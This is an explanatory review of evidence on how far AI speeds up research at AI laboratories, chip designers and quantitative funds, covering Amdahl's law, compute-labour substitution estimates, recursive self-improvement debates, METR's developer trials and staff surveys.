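# Evidence that AI is speeding up research in AI laboratories, chip companies and quantitative funds

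## What research acceleration means and which signs of it are visible from outside

Research acceleration is the factor by which AI speeds up progress in a field of research. If a field makes as much progress in one year with AI as it would have made in two years without it, the acceleration is 2x. Frontier laboratories, which train the most capable general AI models (such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), say that AI now speeds up their own research. Chip designers say the same, as do quantitative funds, which trade on statistical patterns in prices and other data.

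Outsiders can't easily check claims that AI is speeding up research, partly because companies keep their best data private and the claims use different units. A laboratory where AI writes most of the code has not necessarily doubled its rate of progress, though headlines about code often give that impression.

### What researchers in the three industries do

Research at an AI laboratory starts with an idea, such as a change to the training data or to the way a model learns from its errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into choosing among ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Design includes writing and debugging the code. Some of that code is kernels, small programs that each run one mathematical operation on an AI chip, and faster kernels make training cheaper. Running an experiment can be as simple as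 starting a program, but at large scale researchers have to spread the job over many machines and watch for signs of failure. The ideas that do well in experiments go into the training run for the next model, which uses a great many chips for weeks or months.

A chip begins as a specification of what it must do, how fast and on how much power. Engineers write the logic in a hardware description language, then use software to help turn it into a layout, which fixes the position of every transistor and wire. They judge the result by its power, performance and area (PPA). Verification, which checks that the design meets the specification, often takes more labour than the design itself. A factory then takes months to make the first chips, and a mistake found only then can require a new set of masks (the stencils that print the circuit) and add months.

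Researchers at a quantitative fund look for a signal, a measurable quantity that may predict returns, such as a change in the wording of company reports. They backtest it by simulating how trading on it would have performed at past prices, after costs. If it performs well, the fund trades it with a little money and later with more. The fund wants alpha, the return beyond what exposure to known risks explains, but live trading reveals it slowly. A strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1 (its return above the risk-free rate equals its volatility) needs about four years of live results before its average return is two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for distinguishing skill from luck.

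In each industry, a long stretch of computer work, where AI can help most readily, is followed by a test that cannot be rushed.

### Four quantities that people confuse

People who say that AI speeds up research may mean any of four things. The first is the share of the work that AI does, such as the percentage of new code that a model wrote. The second is how long a given task takes with AI and without it. The third is a team's output, which can be counted in merged code, finished experiments, chip layouts or tested signals. The fourth, which most people who ask about acceleration want to know, is the field's rate of progress, meaning how fast models gain abilities or chips gain efficiency.

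Suppose a team at an AI laboratory has enough chips to run 20 sizeable experiments a month. One experiment in ten yields an improvement, so the team finds two a month. A researcher takes two working days to write the code for an experiment. The team then gets coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. AI now writes 90% of the code, preparing an experiment takes two hours, an eighth of the time, and the team has 60 experiments ready each month, three times as many as before. But the chips can still run only 20. If the researchers are no better at picking which 20, they still find two improvements a month, and if every laboratory is in the same position, the field moves no faster than before.

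Computer engineers know this problem as Amdahl's law. The steps that haven't been sped up limit how fast the whole process can go. Real teams would adapt by running smaller experiments, dropping bad ideas earlier, or asking the AI which ideas look promising. Much of the disagreement about research acceleration is about how far they can do this.

Uplift is a gain in the speed or productivity of one person or team on given work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, explains that a tenfold uplift is as if each researcher had ten days, for thinking as well as typing, for every day that passes outside. Cotra warns against equating this with turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people don't get ten times as much done per hour as one. Kwa (2026), also at METR, distinguishes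 the amount of code a researcher produces from the researcher's total useful output, and both from the overall speed of research and development, which also depends on computing power.

The confusion does the most harm with code output, because code is the easiest thing to count. AI may use more lines than a person would for the same function. People also build things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a chart of the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check. People may do some of this because programming with AI is fun. Anthropic publishes figures on the code its staff merge, but concedes in *When AI builds itself* that lines of code measure quantity over quality.

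The rate of research progress is hard to define for quantitative funds. A trading signal tends to stop being profitable when many firms use it, so one fund's faster research may only take returns away from another. It makes more sense to ask whether AI raises a fund's own alpha, and for how long.

### Faster than what?

Written as a ratio, research acceleration is

$$a = \frac{\text{rate of progress with AI help}}{\text{rate of progress without AI help}}$$

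where both rates belong to the same period, the same people and the same computing power. The top of the fraction is at least measurable in principle. The bottom is a counterfactual, what would have happened without AI help. Nobody ever observes it, so every figure for research acceleration contains an estimate of it.

Estimates of acceleration usually compare the current rate of progress with last year's rate, or the rate before AI was useful, instead of the rate expected now without AI. This can overstate the acceleration. If a laboratory's models used to gain 10 points a year on some test and now gain 20, the acceleration looks like 2x. But if a larger stock of chips would have raised the rate to 15 anyway, it is 20/15, or about 1.3x. The comparison can also understate the acceleration. If easy ideas were running out and progress without AI would have slowed to 8 points a year, the acceleration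 is 2.5x. A laboratory that still gains 10 points a year, when it would otherwise have gained 8, has an acceleration of 1.25x even though its chart shows a straight line. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises this possibility in terms of inputs, suggesting that more automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace.

Anthropic has written a working version of the ratio into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will respond as its models grow more dangerous. In Cotra's paraphrase, the policy's threshold requires that the company observe or expect capabilities to advance twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that the speed-up plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from growth in computing power or other inputs. The threshold uses the old rate as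 an estimate of how fast capabilities would advance now without AI's help. The requirement about causes excludes speed-ups that came from elsewhere, but the threshold doesn't adjust for ideas having become harder to find, which would make progress without AI slower than the old rate.

### Rival causes

The most obvious alternative explanation for faster progress is more computing power. A bigger training run yields a more capable model even if nobody has had a new idea, and extra chips let researchers test more of the ideas they have. Kwa estimates that computing power is currently growing threefold a year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of a jump in scores with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, considers whether the company had simply used more computing power than the trend would suggest, in which case later models might return to a slower pace. Sales of AI products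 also pay for new chips, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat as a separate feedback loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. This loop does speed up AI progress, but it doesn't count towards the ratio above because the AI isn't helping with research.

Hiring can also raise output. Dividing output by the number of staff partly corrects for this, provided the count covers the same kinds of staff from year to year. Kwa notes that Anthropic's figure for code per person counts anyone who wrote code in the past twelve months as a contributor. If salespeople start programming, they will probably lower the average, and if occasional programmers stop, the average will rise with no change in anybody's productivity.

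The discovery of a new method can speed up progress for a year or two, whether or not AI helped anyone make it. In 2024, for example, OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and other laboratories soon followed. Similarly, chips improve whenever a factory introduces a finer manufacturing process, because almost any design performs better on it.

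The remaining rival explanation is tuning to benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. A laboratory can choose training material that resembles the tests, which makes scores rise faster than usefulness. The analysis of Mythos Preview also raises this as a reason why Anthropic's internal scores might be higher than those outsiders measure. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish more generally between narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, and broad ones that matter in the wider economy, and models could improve quickly on the narrow kind alone. Quantitative funds face a similar problem when they backtest trading signals. If a researcher tests 1,000 worthless signals, about 50 will pass at the 5% level by luck, and an agent that proposes such signals ten times as fast will produce ten times as many lucky passes in the same period.

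### Recursive self-improvement, and why forecasters care

Unlike the other two fields, AI research makes a product that can itself do research. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that definitions of the term range from any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost everything since the dawn of humanity, to a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. The laboratories disagree in the same way, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). In the same article, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

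In the loose sense, then, recursive self-improvement has been happening for some time, and the dispute is about how strong the loop is. Cunningham and colleagues focus on self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems can keep capabilities advancing faster and faster with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. A steady 2x speed-up would be a large research acceleration but would not meet that definition, and even complete automation might not. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that an explosion need not follow if each idea is harder to find than the last, or if the loop runs short of another input, such as chips for experiments.

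Research acceleration matters to forecasters because it affects the dates they predict. Forecasters who extend the past trend in AI capabilities assume that research will continue at its past pace. If AI is raising that pace, and each generation of models raises it again, the predicted dates could be years too late. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a post quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* that the rate of acceleration determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase. Chan and colleagues add that governments and workers may not adjust any faster when the technology speeds up.

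### What outsiders can see

The evidence comes in kinds that bear on different quantities, and they differ a good deal in how far anyone outside can check them.

| Kind of evidence | What it measures | Who holds the data | Can an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with and without AI | Speed of a task | Whoever ran the trial | Yes, with money and willing experts |
| Staff surveys | The uplift people believe they get | The company or the pollster | Only with staff who agree to answer |
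| Company records of code and tasks | Share of work that AI does; output of a team | The company | No |
| Model scores and time horizons (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate) | Progress in capabilities | Anyone, for released models; the laboratory, for the rest | Yes, for released models |
| Prices and training efficiency | The cost of a fixed level of capability | Public price lists; laboratories' training records | Prices yes, training only in part |
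| Public contests and lists of discoveries | Progress on open problems | Anyone | Yes |
| Kernels and chip designs | Running speed; PPA | The designer | Only if the designer publishes the code or layout |
| Fund returns | Alpha and Sharpe ratio | The fund and its investors | No |
| Reviews with inside access | A company's progress and its causes | The company, which sets terms for the reviewer | No |

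The measurements that outsiders can repeat tend to be the least direct evidence of faster research inside these organizations. METR's *Notes* include studies of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, and of the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the least time. Anyone can count the entries that came from AI. But a small contest with a single clear score is much tidier than the work of a frontier laboratory.

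Researchers have proposed better measures. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI's part in AI research and its effects on progress and oversight. They think outsiders could begin to estimate two of them from public sources, namely how many researchers a company employs and how it divides its computing power among uses. Others need the company's cooperation, including a log of how researchers spend their hours and the proportion of research spending that goes to computing, which could rise as machines take over work from people. Cunningham and colleagues ask the laboratories to report how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing (how little computing it takes to reach a fixed level of capability), how they divide their research budgets among people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produced.

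Some of this information already exists inside the companies. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. It notes that the company's case relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, and that the report only summarized this evidence. Companies also choose what to release, and Chan and colleagues expect them to volunteer strong benchmark results more readily than weak ones because strong results help with marketing and recruiting. Reviewers with inside access may see evidence that readers do not. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

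## How faster work turns into faster progress

Suppose AI can help with a share p of the work in a research project, counted by the hours that work used to take, and does its share s times as fast. The rest takes as long as before. Amdahl's law then gives the speed-up of the whole project:

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Some staff estimates of uplift go as high as 12x. If AI speeds up 60% of the work in a 100-day project by that much (p = 0.6, s = 12), those 60 days shrink to 5. The other 40 days remain, so the project takes 45 days and runs about 2.2 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave those 40 days, so with p = 0.6 the project can't run more than 2.5 times as fast.

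Beyond a certain point, making AI faster hardly increases the overall speed-up. Doubling s from 12 to 24 raises it only from 2.2x to 2.35x. If AI instead becomes able to help with 80% of the work, with s still at 12, the overall speed-up rises to 3.75x.

The law assumes that a project needs its steps in fixed proportions, and researchers are more flexible than that. If code costs almost nothing, they can run ten versions of an analysis and spend less time deciding which one to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling that allows for this. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, with unlimited computing power to do them, research capacity can rise no higher than

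$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

where L is the amount of human labour (and also the capacity without AI), and σ, between 0 and 1, measures how well plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. At σ = 0 the tasks can't make up for each other at all, and the formula gives Amdahl's ceiling, 2.5x for α = 0.6. At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is 2.5 squared, or 6.25x, and it goes to infinity as σ approaches 1. So a list of the tasks that AI can do isn't enough to work out how much it could speed up research.

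### Experiments need chips as well as labour

The same question of substitution arises between labour and chips. AI research needs thinking, which people or AI systems can do, and computing power for experiments. If labour becomes 1% dearer relative to computing, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use more computing per worker, and the elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which that ratio rises. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the standard formula for two inputs:

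$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

F is effective research effort, K is computing power for research, L is now all cognitive labour, human or AI, and γ is the weight of computing. σ is the elasticity of substitution, this time between labour and computing. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits how much the other can add.

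For example, if γ is 0.5 and AI multiplies labour tenfold while the laboratory keeps the same chips, research effort rises by a factor of 4.3 when σ is 2. When σ is 0.5, it rises by a factor of 1.8, and no amount of labour can raise it past twice its original level.

There are sensible arguments for both cases. Better researchers can choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, so they need fewer chips. But someone eventually has to test an idea at close to full scale, and that takes chips however good the researchers are.

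Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using 27 firm-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the ratio of research computing to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. Their first estimate was 2.58, which makes labour and computing strong substitutes.

A second specification uses the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run (its research computing divided by the computing it uses for training). This may be the input that matters, because a test at close to full scale needs more computing as models grow. This specification gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

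| Data used | σ, counting computing power | σ, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 firm-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices worked out differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The answer depends on whether the price used is that of a unit of computing or that of a near-frontier experiment. The price of a unit of computing fell steeply relative to wages while laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, which means they were substituting computing for labour. But models grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, laboratories spent a growing share on computing even as it became more expensive, so they evidently couldn't do without it.

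Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one third of training computing at every laboratory. If the true fraction was different but constant, the estimates would change little. If it changed over time, both could be wrong, the second one badly, because it in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments a laboratory could run never changed. The first specification has better data, but adding training computing to the regression changed the answer, which shouldn't happen if the specification is right. The 0.89 in the last row is also a problem for it. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but the first specification's main estimate is above 1 and 0.89 is below it, which would mean that computing eventually becomes a bottleneck.

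### When progress feeds back into research

So far AI has been a fixed tool. In AI research the tool also gets better as the research succeeds, and a simple equation shows when that makes progress speed up:

$$\text{growth rate of } A = c\,R^{a}A^{-b}$$

A is the level of the technology, such as algorithmic efficiency. R is research effort, and c is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent a measures the return to effort, so 1% more effort raises the growth rate by about a%. The exponent b measures how much harder ideas become to find, so each 1% rise in A lowers the growth rate by about b%.

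When people do all the research, a better algorithm doesn't add researchers, so R has to keep rising for other reasons just to hold the growth rate steady. Once AI does the research, a more efficient algorithm lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones. If R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A raised to the power a − b, so growth speeds up only when a exceeds b. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 32%. If b is 1.2 instead, each doubling cuts the growth rate by 24%, and progress slows even though AI does all the research.

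The assumption that R rises in step with A holds only if AI can do every part of the research and a shortage of chips doesn't hold it back. If labour and computing are complements and the stock of chips is fixed, R stops rising however good the algorithms get. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion then requires b to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the field advances. They find this fairly implausible, because an explosion could then happen with a fixed number of human researchers and no help from AI.

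Time is another constraint. When a exceeds b, A becomes infinite at a finite date in the equation. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that such growth requires the time for each trip round the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. A loop that includes a training run of several weeks can keep accelerating for a while, but the time it takes can't shrink that far.

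### A rough calculation of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI research as a diagram of quantities joined by arrows. Each arrow has a strength, the percentage by which one quantity rises when the one before it rises by 1%. They multiply the strengths along a loop, and in their main calculation, progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

The first number is a/b. When growth is steady, research effort rises just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so a/b equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency, staff and chips each tripled every year, which makes the ratio 1.

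The second is how much a gain in efficiency raises capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. They estimate that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points.

Nobody knows the third quantity, how much each point adds to research effort, so they calculate how large it would have to be to keep the loop going. The 7 points gained from one tripling of efficiency would have to triple research effort, which works out to roughly 15% per point. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

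The comparison period starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. Studies at that time hadn't clearly shown any uplift in engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold uplift in a survey about another model, Mythos Preview. A fourfold uplift over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. On these figures, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs for AI progress to accelerate under its own power, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that this isn't happening yet. They add that the loop seems to be getting stronger, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

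Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it describes only people's own work, which is just part of what goes into research. Research effort would have had to rise roughly tenfold to reach the threshold over those 16 points. A staff estimate of 12x would be enough only if the uplift in people's tasks carried over in full to research effort, which also includes chips.

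Other doubts suggest that the loop may already be strong enough. The 9% is an average, and if the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, the figure for those points would be 19%, above the threshold. The result also depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold a year, but the estimates they list run from 1.5-fold to tenfold. With tenfold growth and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% average. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose", which seems right given this sensitivity, and say that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

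A loop that did pass the threshold might not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes and AI improves only one of them. The other soon accounts for most of the cost, as Amdahl's law again implies. Some improvements also have a hard limit. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only get twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call it a growth spurt when a loop passes the threshold and then falls back below it. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. They start from the common observation that such agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit.

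A lack of new chips could also interrupt the loop. Some algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs, so if a laboratory stopped adding chips, its better algorithms might no longer produce much better models. Sales of better models could pay for more chips, but the calculation leaves out this feedback, partly because it is slower.

### Naam's case against, and the case for compounding

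In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam argued that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply less than twice as strong. In their model, Naam's range would mean that research effort had grown by a factor of only about 1.3 to 1.6 over the 16 points, instead of four. Much of this disagreement therefore depends on how far one believes the engineers.

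Naam relies on OpenAI's own data about research tasks. OpenAI's models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and on 80% of tasks that would take about 15 minutes. On METR's coding tasks, Mythos Preview had an 80% success rate on tasks that would take a person three hours. Naam grants that the two sets of tasks differ, but thinks the gap is far too large for that to explain it. July's results were also close to the average for the first seven months of the year.

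This is good evidence that AI can't yet run a research programme alone. It is weaker evidence about the current loop, because a model that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still make the person correcting it much faster.

His other arguments concern diminishing returns. According to Noahpinion's summary in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Naam argues that each gain in capability adds less speed than the last, that further acceleration needs exponentially more chips and money, and that no acceleration is visible yet. METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic, published after he wrote, counts against the last argument. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly conclude from spending data that each unit of progress has cost more than the one before.

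Adding more agents may not help much either. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that agents working in parallel solve many problems faster, but the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* also points to repetition and waste among large numbers of agents, and predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

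Forecasters who expect compounding think the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from past data that it could, once AI automates AI research. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that better software alone could sustain the acceleration, and adds two further loops, in which AI designs better chips and helps to build more of them. The 50% estimate is roughly what one would expect from the equation if a/b is close to 1, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, because a fully automated laboratory would then sit almost exactly on the dividing line.

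More people have moved towards this view since METR's report on Anthropic. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists among them the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now predicts very rapid progress very soon.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes at length, bases his case on mathematics, where in about three years AI went from failing at four-digit sums to solving a famous open problem. He thinks AI research is similar because it also rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and lets a machine check its answers and practise thousands of times. Naam also expects superhuman AI in fields where checking is easy, so they mostly disagree about how much of AI research is easy to check. A faster kernel is clearly easy to check, but a new training method for large models is harder, because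 a laboratory may need an expensive run to find out whether it works.

Patel also expects automated researchers to work day and night at ten times human speed, so that each would do about 50 times as much in a week as a person. In the earlier example, with the same chips and equal weights, 50 times the labour multiplies research effort by 16 if σ is 2, and by a little less than 2 if σ is 0.5.

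## Trials and surveys of people and agents doing research

The calculations in the last section depend on how much AI speeds people up, and the fourfold figure for Anthropic came from the engineers' own estimates. A randomised trial can check such estimates. The experimenters randomly choose which tasks a person may use AI for, and the tasks done without AI show roughly how long the others would have taken without it.

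### METR's two trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 developers of open-source software, whose code is public. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks in total, which took two hours on average.

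Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. The developers thought they had worked at 1.25x their speed without AI, but they had worked at 0.84x, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

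The developers timed their own work, so the slowdown is also based on self-reports. But their error was in guessing how long a task would have taken under the other rule, which is much harder than noting how long it took.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for five of 21 possible causes of the slowdown. The developers expected too much of AI and already knew their code very well. The projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable (the developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions), and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to inexperience with AI, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. But AI slowed those who had used it about as much as the others, and the developers as a group showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with the tool.

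With AI, the developers also wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, so measuring output by lines of code would have shown a gain.

These results are out of date because the tools have changed so much. METR (2026) started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, in which 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more), though both intervals include no effect.

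METR thinks these estimates are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

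Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI, and AI cuts seven of them to 9.5 hours and the other three to 1 hour. AI then reduces the total from 100 hours to 69.5, a saving of about 30%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%. METR argues that the bias is limited because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, but a minority can still cause a large bias if those tasks have the largest gains.

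*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis of METR's data, estimated a speed-up of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If gains rise with expectations within the sample, the tasks missing from it probably had even larger gains. But 12% is a modest gain for tasks on which developers expected a large one.

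Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the new data as a sign of "material acceleration", but the two intervals include zero, so they can't support that claim. In its longer account, METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the change since early 2025. METR's belief that AI now helps developers more comes largely from talking to them.

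Trials that assign set tasks avoid the selection problem, because participants can't withhold any. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier trials of this kind that found speed-ups of 56% and 21%. But the 56% speed-up was for writing a very basic web server, and an AI model's training data probably contain many of those. Anthropic's researchers tested software engineers on a programming library that was new to them. According to Scientific American, the engineers with AI were slightly faster than the control group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

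METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay. It also expects trials to become more expensive as AI improves, because participants must still do half the tasks without AI.

### More code than software

Company records cover far more people than these trials, but the companies did not randomly assign who would use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling output with AI within twelve months. The company measured output in pull requests, which are packages of code changes that developers submit for review before adding them to the main code. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

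Some of that rise might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came gradually with further use.

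The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Heavy AI use may increase developers' output, or developers may use AI heavily because they have more work to do. A simple before-and-after estimate puts the average effect of adopting AI at 42%. Two stricter methods put it at 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. These methods understate an effect that grows with use, according to He and colleagues.

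The target for pull requests doesn't seem to have led people to split their work into smaller ones, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The projects in METR's first trial were ten years old on average, so the age of the code may partly explain why that trial found a slowdown and this company saw a gain.

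Reviewing the extra code was harder than writing it. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers made up the difference. Developers didn't reverse changes more often than before, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and doesn't show how hard the code will be to maintain. Spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months.

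He and colleagues couldn't tell how much the added code accomplished. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, came closer to measuring this by following the work through to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. The table shows their estimates for adopters of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

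| Output | Level after adopting AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the figure for releases includes no effect from agents that work alone, because they can't release software directly. But autocomplete, an older tool, also raised lines of code far more than releases, by 228% compared with 10%.

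The number of new apps has also risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and less on Google Play. But people's total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues checked. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may not have found them yet.

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review, test and launch what AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. With that elasticity and equal weights in the two-input formula from the last section, ten times as much code would raise output by only 26%, and unlimited code would add almost nothing more.

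This might affect research at an AI laboratory less, because experimental code doesn't need customers. Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code per person as they did before 2025, and estimates that coding agents alone make a researcher about 2.5 times as productive. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model puts the productivity gain at the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. Kwa's figure is lower partly because AI probably helps less with the most important code. If AI also writes nearly twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing, the estimate falls to about 2 times.

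Kwa's method assumes that researchers write extra code only when it is worth their time. The same square-root rule would predict about four times as much useful output from the 17-fold rise in lines of code on GitHub, but releases rose by 30%. The comparison is rough, because a release can contain more than it used to and the two groups do different work. Still, it suggests that lines of code are a poor basis for estimating a researcher's productivity.

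### What staff believe about their own work

Surveys are cheap and easy to run inside an AI laboratory. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how much faster AI made them and, separately, how much more value they produced with it. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording. One version of the value question asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them.

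METR explains the difference with the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website. Suppose the website takes 4 hours of a 40-hour week and would have taken 30 times as long, or 120 hours, by hand. AI then makes the week's work 3.9 times as fast (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30). But the academic would never have spent 120 hours on the website, and the website may add little to the research.

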